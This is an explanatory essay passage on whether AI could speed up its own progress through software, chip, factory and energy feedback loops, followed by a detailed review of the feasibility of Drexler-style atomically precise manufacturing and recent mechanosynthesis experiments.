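METR's main analysis compares two straight lines, a shallow one before October 2025 and a steeper one after it. This can detect a speed-up but can't show whether it is compounding. After a one-time change, scores would continue along the steeper line, whereas with compounding the line would keep bending upwards even if staff and compute grew no faster than before. So far, nostalgebraist sees one bend each at OpenAI and Anthropic, followed in both cases by a roughly straight line. A second bend at Anthropic, with no new training method to explain it, would be much stronger evidence of compounding than the first.

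Productivity could also rise without progress speeding up further. Cotra's argument implies that AI has to help researchers more and more just to keep progress at its new speed. If staff became 20 and then 40 times as productive while scores still rose by 29 points a year, diminishing returns would be cancelling out the gains.

Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish the spending figures mentioned earlier, how fast their algorithmic efficiency improves, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The efficiency and spending figures would replace most of the guesswork about *r*, and the spending figures would also test Tadepalli's objection. Cunningham and colleagues also propose a randomized trial to measure how much each additional ECI point helps. A company could give some teams its newest model a few weeks before the others and compare their results. If the gain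 per point rose from one model to the next and passed the threshold, the loop would be close to sustaining itself.

Outsiders can also count discoveries, a measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks or on people's impressions of their own productivity. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had increased the rate of discovery. Such counts are more useful for mathematics than for AI research, because AI companies have little reason to publish their best algorithms when competitors could use them.

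## Chips, factories and energy

Even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself, as Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation suggests, AI could speed up its own progress by increasing the supply of computing power. It could design better chips for existing factories to make. AI and robots could also build more factories, which would make more chips to run more AI.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, separates these two hardware loops because their delays differ. Training a new AI model takes about three months. Improving chips takes many months, because factories have to adopt the new technology and then make enough chips to have an effect. Building new factories takes years. AI would probably take over these kinds of work in the same order. AI companies have records of their own research and can test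 ideas on a computer, whereas much of what chip makers know passes from master to apprentice, and their experiments need real materials. Building and running factories would also require much better robots.

An explosion could need one, two or all three loops. The table gives Forethought's estimates, which it calls very rough.

| Type of explosion | Work that AI takes over | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to increase effective compute |
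|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months | About 50% | 12 powers of ten |
| AI-technology | AI and chip research | Many months | About 75% | 18 powers of ten |
| Full-stack | AI and chip research, and all the labour of making chips | Years | About 90% | 23 powers of ten |

Taken alone, the chip-design loop has a 65% chance of accelerating and the factory loop 80%, assuming that AI already does the work and ignoring regulation and war. The chip-design estimate is based on the historical record, in which computing power per dollar doubled about five times for each doubling of research inputs. Those inputs included laboratories and equipment as well as people's thinking, so AI labour alone would achieve less. The argument for factories is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in their design makes the next doubling faster, unless raw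 materials become much harder to extract. But nobody has robots that can do all the work, from mining to running a chip factory.

### How weak loops add up

Two feedback loops that would each slow down alone can accelerate together, because both expand the same AI workforce. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on its software efficiency multiplied by the computing power of its chips. Suppose *r* is 0.7 for software and 0.6 for chip design. When cumulative research effort doubles in both fields, efficiency doubles 0.7 times and computing power 0.6 times. The workforce therefore doubles 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 times, while cumulative effort has doubled only once. Leaving delays aside, progress accelerates if the two values of *r* add up to more than one. More computing power also eases the shortage of chips for experiments.

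Davidson and colleagues work out a similar condition for the whole economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They add a financial loop, in which AI raises output and some of the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that AI would have to do only 13% of the tasks in every sector to cause an explosion. At 8%, it would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to an explosion as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns have diminished slowly in hardware.

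The 13% threshold is calculated with σ equal to one, which means the tasks left to people never hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti's weak links would raise the threshold or remove it, unless AI kept taking over new tasks fast enough. Even without weak links, an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to explode. The calculation is therefore better evidence that the loops strengthen one another than that 13% would be enough.

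### How much room each loop has

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) explains where the estimates of room come from. For software, it follows Davidson and Houlden's comparison with human learning but starts from the 10²⁹ operations that it expected GPT-6 to need for training, instead of 10²⁸. That adds one power of ten to their estimate, for a total of 9 to 15 and a midpoint of 12. (The summary of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives 13.)

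This is the least reliable of the estimates. Its range spans a factor of a million. The starting point also now looks too high, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. If the first AI to match top researchers took 10²⁷ operations to train, the midpoint would fall from 12 to 10.

Forethought measures chip technology in operations per joule of energy. Today's AI chips manage about 10¹³. Epoch AI estimates that the current way of making chips leaves room for a 200-fold improvement, or about two powers of ten. The physical limit, derived later in this section, is about six and a half powers of ten above today's level, which Forethought rounds down to six. The limit is well established, but nobody knows how to get near it.

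Forethought uses available energy to estimate how far chip production could grow. AI chips use 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity by its estimate, and it supposes this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could also raise the total energy supply 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would allow 300,000 times as much computing, or a little over five orders of magnitude. Capturing all of the Sun's output from space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

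The 3,000-fold figure is generous. People use about 20 terawatts of power, and 3,000 times that is well over half of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. Today's solar panels could not supply that much even if they covered the whole planet. But a tenth as much energy would still leave room for production to grow more than 10,000-fold, so the estimate for production is less fragile than the one for software.

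Forethought estimates that if capabilities keep rising with effective compute as they have so far, software could add about four more jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Better chips could add two, and more chips on Earth another two.

### Lithography machines

Chip factories print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that do this. ASML (2026) says it can make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It plans to increase that number by 30% in 2027 and is looking into another 30% increase in 2028, which would bring capacity to about 110 machines a year. According to *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026), the company can do this without building new cleanrooms.

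ASML's expanded EUV capacity will not be enough to meet demand. By July 2026, customers had already booked nearly all of it through 2027, according to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*. In October, ASML warned that it could not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026). Shilov's *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that some customers want to secure orders for 2030.

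These figures suggest that growth in computing power will slow. The world's AI compute has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, but ASML's output is growing only 1.3-fold. AI chip production has grown faster than that partly by taking factory capacity from other products, which can't continue once AI chips use most of the advanced capacity. If chips then improved 1.35-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI assumed in its work on training times, and factories expanded in line with ASML's output, computing power would grow about 1.8-fold a year.

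AI could help most by improving the machines that chip factories already have. ASML sells upgrades for these machines, and those sales reached €3.3 billion in one quarter (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). Better chip designs can also get more computing out of each silicon wafer. Making more EUV machines is harder to speed up, because it requires specialized parts and skilled assembly as well as good ideas.

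### Factories, power and cooling

TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. AI could shorten the design work, the paperwork and the months of adjustment before a new factory produces enough working chips. Robots might speed up construction, but a finished factory still couldn't make these chips until its lithography machines arrived.

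Data centres then need electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024) found that a typical US power project completed in 2023 had applied to join the grid nearly five years earlier. Some AI companies avoid the queue by installing gas turbines on site, although turbines have waiting lists too. AI could speed up grid operators' engineering studies for each new connection, but not the manufacture of turbines and transformers, at least until robots take over factory work.

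At the present pace, the electricity supply would soon limit AI's growth. If computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and energy efficiency improves 1.35-fold, AI's electricity use grows about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the hundredfold rise that Forethought considers possible would take only about five years. After that, AI could grow only as fast as the world built power plants.

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. A one-gigawatt data centre cooled entirely by evaporating water would need about 35,000 tonnes of water a day, so many operators recirculate liquid and release the heat to the air instead. Companies usually install cooling while they build the rest of the data centre, so it seldom determines when the data centre is finished. In 2016, Google reported that machine learning from DeepMind had cut the energy used for cooling in its data centres by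 up to 40%. But the remaining gain is small. If cooling and other overheads add 50% to the electricity that the chips use, eliminating them would free enough power for at most 1.5 times as many chips.

### Capital

Companies can raise money in weeks, but only if investors believe they will get it back. Today's growth therefore can't last long unless AI earns very large profits. Suppose companies spend $1 trillion on AI chips and data centres in one year, and this spending grows 2.4-fold a year. Four years later it would be about $33 trillion, roughly the whole world's annual investment today. Spending could keep growing beyond that only if AI made the economy itself much larger, as in the financial loop in Davidson and colleagues' model.

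### What limited hardware looks like

China has plenty of power but is short of AI chips. The Chinese company Huawei makes far fewer of them than the American company Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Export controls have prevented ASML from ever selling EUV machines to Chinese factories.

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, which is one reason Forethought thinks a software explosion would most likely happen there first. A country with fewer chips would start at a disadvantage it could not quickly overcome. A full-stack explosion might instead favour countries such as China and Saudi Arabia, which are able and willing to expand industry quickly.

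### The physical ceiling

A law of physics sets a minimum on the energy that ordinary computing uses. Take a bit of memory that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Physicists measure its disorder, or entropy, as *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, which reduces its entropy to zero. But the second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least *k* ln 2. Heat *Q* flowing into surroundings at absolute temperature *T* raises their entropy by *Q*/*T*. Therefore

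*Q* ≥ *kT* ln 2.

This is Landauer's limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, it is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, or about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. Cooling the chip doesn't get around the limit. Erasure takes less energy at a lower temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator uses all the energy saved to pump the heat out to a warm room.

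To compare this limit with real chips, Forethought estimates how many bits each operation erases. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit result erases at least eight bits, and Forethought assumes ten. The limit is then about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, three million times what today's chips achieve. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, performs about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second on 1,000 watts, so each operation uses nearly eight million times the minimum energy.

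Erasing only ten bits per multiplication is optimistic for conventional circuits. A standard 8-bit multiplier contains several hundred logic gates, and most of them lose information at intermediate steps. If each multiplication erased 300 bits, the maximum efficiency would be about 10¹⁸ operations per joule, and the remaining room for improvement would be five orders of magnitude instead of six and a half.

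Reversible computing would avoid the limit, which applies only when a computer loses information. An AND gate turns two bits into one, so nobody can tell from an output of 0 what the inputs were. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. In 1973, Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation this way. It saves the answer, then runs the calculation backwards to clear its working memory without erasing anything.

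Reversible computing would have no fixed minimum of energy per operation, but its programs need extra steps and memory, and its circuits save energy mainly by running slowly. If they run at a tenth of the speed, each operation wastes roughly a tenth as much energy, but doing the same work in the same time takes ten times as many chips, so chip production would become a tighter limit.

### How fast hardware could drive progress

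If AI made chips improve ten times as fast as they do now, their efficiency would rise about twentyfold a year, and the 200-fold improvement available with current methods would be complete in less than two years. In practice it would take longer, because factories need many months to put each new design into production. The world's stock of AI computing power now grows 3.3-fold a year, so it takes about four and a half years to grow 200-fold. At that growth rate, about 70% of the stock is less than a year old, so older chips would be only a modest drag.

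The factory loop would begin more slowly. *The industrial explosion* tentatively estimates that, with current physical technology and abundant AI labour, self-replicating robots might double in number in about a year. That is slower than today's growth in AI compute, but the robots would enlarge the whole industrial base instead of taking a larger share of it. The 300,000-fold increase available on Earth would take 18 doublings, or 18 years at one doubling a year. If each doubling made robots 20% faster to build, all 18 would take less than six years.

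Forethought thinks it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double every day or so, about a hundred times as fast as it has recently. One argument is that fruit flies, each with a brain, double in number within days. However, flies grow from food that already contains most of the molecules they need, and their brains can't run arbitrary software. The example shows that fast replication is physically possible, but not that factories could achieve it.

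Hardware alone could produce years of progress in months only if its delays were shorter than they are now. In Forethought's "gradual" scenario, a full-stack explosion starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and takes off only as the delays shrink. In its "bumpy" scenario, a software explosion fades after improving software by a factor of about 1,000, and a slow industrial expansion follows. In its "rapid" scenario, software improves by a factor of a million or more within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays before progress slows. The early obstacles in all three are lithography machines, power plants and money, since the thermodynamic limit is still a factor of 100,000 or more away. Making computers without lithography, such as by building them atom by atom, could remove the first obstacle.

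## Whether advanced nanotechnology is feasible and what it would add

Building computers atom by atom would require a kind of nanotechnology that does not exist yet. The term usually refers to more modest technology. The official US definition, discussed in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), covers structures and devices that have new properties because of their small size, generally about 100 nanometres or less. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, or several atoms wide. In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), the physicist Richard Jones lists typical products such as stain-resistant trousers, better sun creams and tennis rackets reinforced with carbon nanotubes.

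Atomically precise manufacturing, also called molecular manufacturing, would make products in useful quantities with every atom's place and bonds determined by design. Researchers can already arrange atoms one by one with a microscope, or fold strands of DNA into shapes. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that reviewed the field, doesn't count either as atomically precise manufacturing, because neither is a programmable way to make large objects.

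### Drexler's design

The engineer Eric Drexler set out the most detailed design in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). It relies on mechanosynthesis, which means forming chosen chemical bonds by mechanically positioning reactive molecules. In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid collide at random, so they can react in the wrong place. A machine that holds a reactive molecule over one spot prevents most unwanted reactions by keeping the molecule away from other places where it could react.

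Drexler imagined a factory that would fit on a desk and could make more factories. He explained how it would work in an exchange of letters with the chemist Richard Smalley, which Baum (2003) introduces in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. The smallest machines would join molecules into parts, larger machines would assemble the parts, and conveyors would carry everything between them under computer control. The parts would be made of diamond or similarly stiff materials, so that heat could not shake them far out of position.

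Small machines would also be fast. A part a million times smaller can move back and forth a million times as often, so Drexler argued that a factory of such parts could produce a million times as much for its weight. The table shows some of the capabilities Open Philanthropy lists from *Nanosystems*.

| Capability | Drexler's figure |
|---|---|
| Precision in positioning reactive molecules | About 0.1 nanometre |
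| Operations per device | Over a million a second |
| Time to build a one-kilogram object | Under 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) |
| Time for a production system to double its own capital | Under 10,000 seconds |
| Tensile strength of large components | Over 50 gigapascals, about 25 times that of very strong steel |

These are theoretical estimates for machines that nobody has built. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Jacob, 2024) concludes that the mathematics in Drexler's book works well enough to be interesting, even if real machines turned out slower and weaker than he suggests, but that only a handful of relevant experiments exist.

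### Mechanical computers

Drexler's computers would calculate with sliding rods instead of electric currents. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* calls this design the best-characterized mechanical nanocomputer. Two rods with knobs on them cross at right angles, and the position of the first rod determines whether its knob blocks the second rod or lets it slide. A transistor works similarly, but a voltage controls whether a current can flow. With enough rod crossings, a computer could do any calculation.

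Each logic gate would take up about 10 cubic nanometres and switch in about 0.1 nanoseconds, which is slower than a modern transistor. Its advantages would be small size and low energy use. A gate would waste less than 10⁻²¹ joules each time it switched, which is below Landauer's limit at room temperature, so most of the computing would have to be reversible.

Drexler estimates that a complete computer built with advanced nanotechnology would carry out 10¹⁶ instructions per joule. That is over 2,000 times the figure for Nvidia's B200 chip, which performs about 4.5 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule. The comparison is rough because an instruction and an 8-bit operation are different amounts of work. But a 2,000-fold improvement would be ten times the 200-fold improvement that Epoch AI thinks is still possible with the current way of making chips.

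Drexler also proposed a compact parallel computer that performs 10²¹ instructions a second. At the same efficiency, it would use 100 kilowatts, the amount of heat he thought a cooling system could remove from a cubic centimetre. By this rough comparison, a machine the size of a sugar cube could replace about 220,000 B200 chips, which together use 220 megawatts.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

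Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules), argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that machines like Drexler's were impossible. A chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, and the mechanical fingers needed to control each of them would not fit in the space. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that atoms would bond to the fingers holding them, so the machine could not release them in the right place.

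Drexler replied that his machines have no such fingers and don't need them. They would position whole reactive molecules, and the atoms in a molecule already hold one another in place. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in living cells, also guide reactions precisely without gripping each atom.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he pointed out that enzymes work in water. Living things can't make steel, copper, aluminium or silicon crystals, so he argued that a water-based assembler could not build most of modern technology. A machine that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody knew. Drexler answered that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes, and that mechanical positioning would add control to such reactions. If a reaction gave the wrong product, an engineer could change the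 molecules, the angle or the target.

In his last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together usually produces a reaction, but seldom the one you want. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions and products would work reliably.

This last objection is Smalley's best, because only experiments can show how long the list is. His claim that controlled chemistry needs water is much weaker, since manufacturers grow diamond from hot gas without any liquid. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler said he had heard of scientists who agreed with Smalley's conclusions, but had found none willing to endorse that claim. Philip Moriarty, a physicist who has tried mechanosynthesis, told IEEE Spectrum (*Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*) that Smalley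 had raised important criticisms but misunderstood key parts of the idea. However, Moriarty also thinks Drexler chose an unusually suitable material in diamond, and sees no reason to expect the method to extend to nearly every element.

### Heat and surface forces

Richard Jones objects more to the machinery than to the chemistry. At the nanometre scale, surrounding molecules constantly knock a machine about, and heat makes its parts flex. Surfaces also attract each other strongly, so moving parts may stick together. Molecular machines in living cells use the shaking from heat to help them move, and the attraction between some of their surfaces to assemble themselves. Jones therefore expects more from a nanotechnology that copies cells than from miniature gears and bearings.

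A short calculation shows how much heat matters for positioning. If a mechanism resists being pushed aside like a spring of stiffness *S*, heat typically displaces it by

*x* = √(*kT*/*S*),

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. For a mechanism with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at room temperature, *x* is about 0.02 nanometres. It would be out of place by 0.1 nanometres or more only about once in a million times. Heat alone therefore doesn't rule out Drexler's precision, as long as the machines are stiff enough.

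But the calculation covers only a tool that an arm holds still, and a factory also needs parts that slide and turn for a long time without sticking or wearing out. On his blog Soft Machines, Jones said he would like to see a simulation of a moderately complex mechanism, such as a gearbox, at room temperature.

In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, on Soft Machines, Jones writes that Drexler's *Nanosystems* contains no obvious errors and that its proposals don't obviously break any physical laws. He objects that many vital components are "black boxes", with a known function but no worked-out design, and that nobody knows how to get from present technology to the first machine. Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, replied that several of Jones's points were well-known research challenges and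 "not showstoppers".

### Two inconclusive reviews

Congress asked the National Research Council to determine whether self-assembly, in which molecules join up by themselves, was a feasible way to manufacture materials and devices (*Molecular Self-Assembly*, 2006). The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of researchers who want to build a factory like Drexler's, quotes the findings. The Council's committee considered self-assembly feasible for simple products but unlikely to work for large numbers of complex objects, because the chance of a mistake rises with the number of parts.

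The committee found no specific technical flaws in Drexler's calculations, but it wouldn't rely on them. It said nobody could yet predict the range of reactions, the error rates, the speed or the energy efficiency of such systems. It had learned of no experiments that would support a prediction, so it recommended doing some.

Open Philanthropy's later review was brief and based mainly on conversations with five people, including Drexler, Jones and Moriarty. Its author, Nick Beckstead, had previously worked with Drexler. Most of the five found it plausible that some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle, and Beckstead knew of no generally accepted proof that it was or wasn't. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate, thought a version powerful enough to change society might take only a decade, given a lot of money and an agreed plan. The other three expected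 it to take longer.

### The CBN experiments

In a 2004 discussion on Soft Machines, Moriarty observed that nobody had demonstrated any of the reaction steps in *Nanosystems*. That is no longer a fair criticism of mechanosynthesis as a whole. CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that receives money from the Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government, has now removed and added chosen atoms by mechanical movement.

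The experiments use a scanning tunnelling microscope. In the ordinary kind, a sharp metal needle moves just above a surface while electrons jump across the gap. The current depends on the width of the gap, so it reveals the positions of atoms. But the needle is a poor chemical tool because researchers rarely know how the atoms at its tip are arranged, and the arrangement can change.

In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed this arrangement. Their probe is a silicon pyramid about 200 micrometres tall. Heating it to 1,200 °C leaves a clean, flat terrace at the top, tens of nanometres across. Opposite the terrace is another piece of silicon with tall, thin molecules scattered over it. When the probe passes over one of these molecules, the molecule acts like a needle tip and produces an image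 of the terrace. It can also react with the terrace, so the terrace is the workpiece and the molecules are the tools. The researchers can use one tool for a reaction and then move to a fresh one to inspect the result.

The tool molecule has a rigid cage of carbon atoms with one germanium atom in it. Three legs attach the cage to the silicon. Two more carbon atoms stand on the germanium, and an iodine atom caps them until the tool is needed. A voltage removes the iodine, leaving a carbon atom that bonds very readily. In their first experiment, Barrera and colleagues used this carbon atom to pull single hydrogen atoms off the terrace and succeeded in 27 of 28 trials.

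Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, then used the same tool to build something. They started with a terrace covered in hydrogen and transferred two carbon atoms at a time:

1. They remove two hydrogen atoms with pulses of voltage, leaving a pair of silicon atoms that are free to bond.
2. They remove the iodine cap from a tool, away from the building site.
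3. They line up the tool with the middle of the pair and set the voltage to zero, so that only mechanical movement drives the reaction.
4. They bring the two surfaces together and pull them apart again, going 0.05 nanometres closer each time and making a new image after each attempt.
5. When the tool comes close enough, its outer carbon atom bonds to one of the silicon atoms. As the surfaces separate, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, and both carbon atoms stay on the terrace.
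6. The two-carbon unit tips over and bonds to the other silicon atom.
7. The researchers move to a fresh tool and check the result.

Steps 5 and 6 come from simulations, because the microscope images show only what was there before and after. The images match the simulations' predictions and don't match other known structures.

Cowie and colleagues could also join carbon to carbon and make a chain of four atoms by aiming a new tool at a unit already in place. The table shows the results for each stage of building two such chains side by side.

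| Stage | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a two-carbon unit | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second unit beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one unit to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other unit to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Multiplying the four success rates gives a 70% chance of completing the eight-atom structure without a mistake. The last stage is the hardest, perhaps because the new unit can accidentally bond with the neighbouring chain. In another test, the researchers placed nine two-carbon units in the shape of an X. Units stayed intact for days to weeks after being placed.

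*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) tested the same tool on bare silicon, with no hydrogen to protect the surface. The tool was much less reliable there, leaving its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulling out a silicon atom instead. The researchers then made a tool for removing silicon atoms, with shorter legs and with the germanium atom replaced by carbon, which holds the two-carbon unit more tightly. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin. They used it to carve an L-shaped pattern by removing about ten atoms. When one attempt left a stray silicon atom on the surface, they went back and removed it.

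All of this requires extreme conditions. The carbon transfers took place at about 4 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, in a chamber with a pressure of less than a trillionth of an atmosphere. Silicon removal at 77 kelvin (−196 °C) is easier, since liquid nitrogen is cheap. CBN has filed patents on the work and keeps the underlying data private, so other laboratories will find it harder to repeat.

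### What the experiments settle

The results are strong evidence against Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection. The tool holds two reactive carbon atoms firmly while the researchers position it, then releases the atoms where the researchers want them. The results also count against his "fat fingers" objection, since a single well-shaped molecule controls the reaction without anything gripping the individual atoms. The experiments take place in a vacuum, so precise chemistry doesn't require water.

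*Mechanosynthesis*, an essay on a cryonics website, concludes that the problems Smalley raised have turned out to be design problems, at least in these simple cases. That seems right, but Smalley wasn't wrong about everything. He said a robot arm would need a specially shaped molecule at its end to guide the reaction, and the CBN tool is one, though it is far simpler than an enzyme.

The experiments provide little evidence on whether the list of reliable reactions is very short. So far the list includes removing hydrogen, removing silicon, adding two carbon atoms to silicon and adding two more to those. Nobody has yet used this method to make a piece of diamond, a moving part or another tool. Each tool also works only once, because CBN has no way to reload it.

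The results also leave Richard Jones's objections unresolved. Heat displaces a part nearly nine times as far at room temperature as at 4 kelvin, and no part of these structures has to slide or turn. A factory could run at a low temperature, but it would have to pump out its own heat, and running at Drexler's speeds would produce a lot of it.

### From a few atoms to a gram

A success rate of 93% per step is excellent for a new kind of chemistry but far too low for manufacturing without error correction. Nine steps in a row would all succeed about half the time (0.93⁹ = 0.52), and a hundred would all succeed 0.07% of the time.

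Drexler's simplest self-copying machine would need far more steps. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes it as having about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, and fitting into a cube 100 nanometres wide. Drexler thought it could work with an error rate as high as one in 100 million. CBN's 7% error rate is seven million times higher. The silicon tool succeeded 163 times in a row, but that record is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2%, which is still far above Drexler's limit.

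Correcting mistakes would greatly change this calculation. If a machine could detect and undo every failure, then try again, a 93% success rate would mean only about 8% more attempts. But to have an even chance of completing ten million steps without a flaw, it could miss only about one failure in a million. CBN's researchers have corrected one kind of error, by hand, and they inspect each step by scanning the surface, which is far too slow for a factory.

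Speed is the other problem. A gram of carbon contains 5 × 10²² atoms. As *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* points out, one device that placed a million atoms a second would take more than a billion years to make a gram of product. To make a gram in an hour, a factory would need

5 × 10²² ÷ (10⁶ × 3,600) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹³ devices.

If engineers could build one such device every second, they would need 440,000 years to make 1.4 × 10¹³ of them. The devices therefore have to copy themselves, or some other process has to produce them in huge numbers at once. With self-replication, one device could reach that total within 44 doublings. This would take about five days at Drexler's figure of under 10,000 seconds per doubling, and less than four years at one doubling a month. Self-replication is therefore far more important than the speed of any single device. Machines fixed inside a factory could achieve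 it by making the parts for the next factory, so free-roaming robots aren't required.

### Starting with protein and DNA

Drexler favours letting the first machines assemble themselves from protein and DNA rather than starting with microscopes. He proposed this in *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks* (2015), a presentation to the US Department of Energy. Each machine would be a box 50 to 100 nanometres across that works like a 3D printer in a liquid. A gram would contain about 10¹⁵ of them, which would largely solve the problem of making enough machines. Living cells already make protein cheaply, and they copy themselves.

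The machine would move a catalyst, a molecule that speeds up a reaction, to a chosen spot on the product to make that spot reactive. Building blocks about a nanometre wide would then drift in from the liquid and attach wherever the surface was reactive. The operator would then replace the liquid with one that carries another kind of block. Each motor would contain hundreds of molecules that change shape under light, so it could keep working when some of them failed. Three colours of light would control movement in three directions.

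Protein is much softer than diamond, but the blocks are much larger than atoms. If reactive spots are one nanometre apart and the machine has a stiffness of 0.25 newtons per metre, heat displaces the tool by about 0.13 nanometres. Drexler calculates that heat would move it to the wrong spot less than once in 10¹⁴ times. He tentatively suggests that a gram of machines might make a few grams of product a day.

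Later generations would use smaller blocks, denser bonds and stiffer materials, and would eventually make machines like those in *Nanosystems*. This transition is the weakest part of the plan. Jones also prefers to start with soft materials, but told Open Philanthropy that he doubts soft machines could ever build the hard ones. Moriarty favours the direct route with microscopes, which CBN is taking. CBN can form strong bonds at exact positions but has no way to do it in bulk, while biology can make enormous numbers of machines but not from diamond.

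### What nanotechnology would add to an intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion doesn't need nanotechnology, because it runs on existing chips. Nanotechnology would matter for the hardware loop, where the main obstacles are lithography machines, factories that take years to build, and electricity.

A factory that could copy itself would remove the first two obstacles. At Drexler's figure of 10,000 seconds per copy, the 300,000-fold expansion that Forethought considers possible on Earth would take about 50 hours. Actual growth would be slower, because mines, power plants and cooling systems could not keep up. But even if Drexler's figure is too optimistic by a factor of a thousand, the factories would double every four months, about three times as fast as the earlier estimate for robots with current technology, which was about one doubling a year.

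More energy-efficient computing would help with the third obstacle. If mechanical computers did 2,000 times as much work per joule, AI companies could do 2,000 times as much computing on the same electricity. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, the world's stock of AI compute takes more than six years to grow that much.

Atomic precision could also improve ordinary electronics before anyone builds a nanofactory. Cowie and colleagues mention molecular-scale circuits and quantum devices, which might need only a few precisely placed atoms. But atomic precision would do little for AI chips as long as atoms have to be placed one at a time. A B200 has about 208 billion transistors, so a microscope that made one change per second would need about 6,600 years to change each transistor once.

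Nanotechnology would also have to outperform the chips available by the time it is developed. Jones argues on his blog that it should be judged by whether its benefits over the technology of several decades from now justify the difficulty, and he doubts that Drexler's version will pass that test.

### How quickly AI could develop it

The slow progress since 1992 is weak evidence that the problem is extremely hard, because hardly anyone was working on it. The Nanofactory Collaboration values its members' time and equipment at about $200,000 a year from 2001 to 2007 and about $800,000 a year from 2008 to 2010. Once CBN had larger funding and dozens of researchers, it published three kinds of controlled reaction within about six months. Superhuman AI would bring a much larger effort than CBN's.

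AI could take over the design work almost immediately. The Collaboration spent three years, until 2007, calculating how nine tools could carry out 65 sequences of reactions to build diamond and graphene. With enough computing power, AI systems might do the same for thousands of tools in weeks. AI could also run microscopes day and night and recognize failed reactions from the images. It would also help develop protein machines, since systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold already predict protein shapes well.

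But calculation can't yet replace experiments, because it is a good guide only when the competing bond energies are far apart. Cowie and colleagues calculated the strength of the two bonds that compete as the tool pulls away, and found the germanium bond slightly stronger than the silicon bond. That would leave the carbon on the tool, yet in the experiments it nearly always stayed on the terrace. The difference was too small for the method to predict the outcome. Calculation succeeded with the redesigned silicon tool. Blue and colleagues expected its stronger bond to favour removing silicon, and the tool removed silicon every time.

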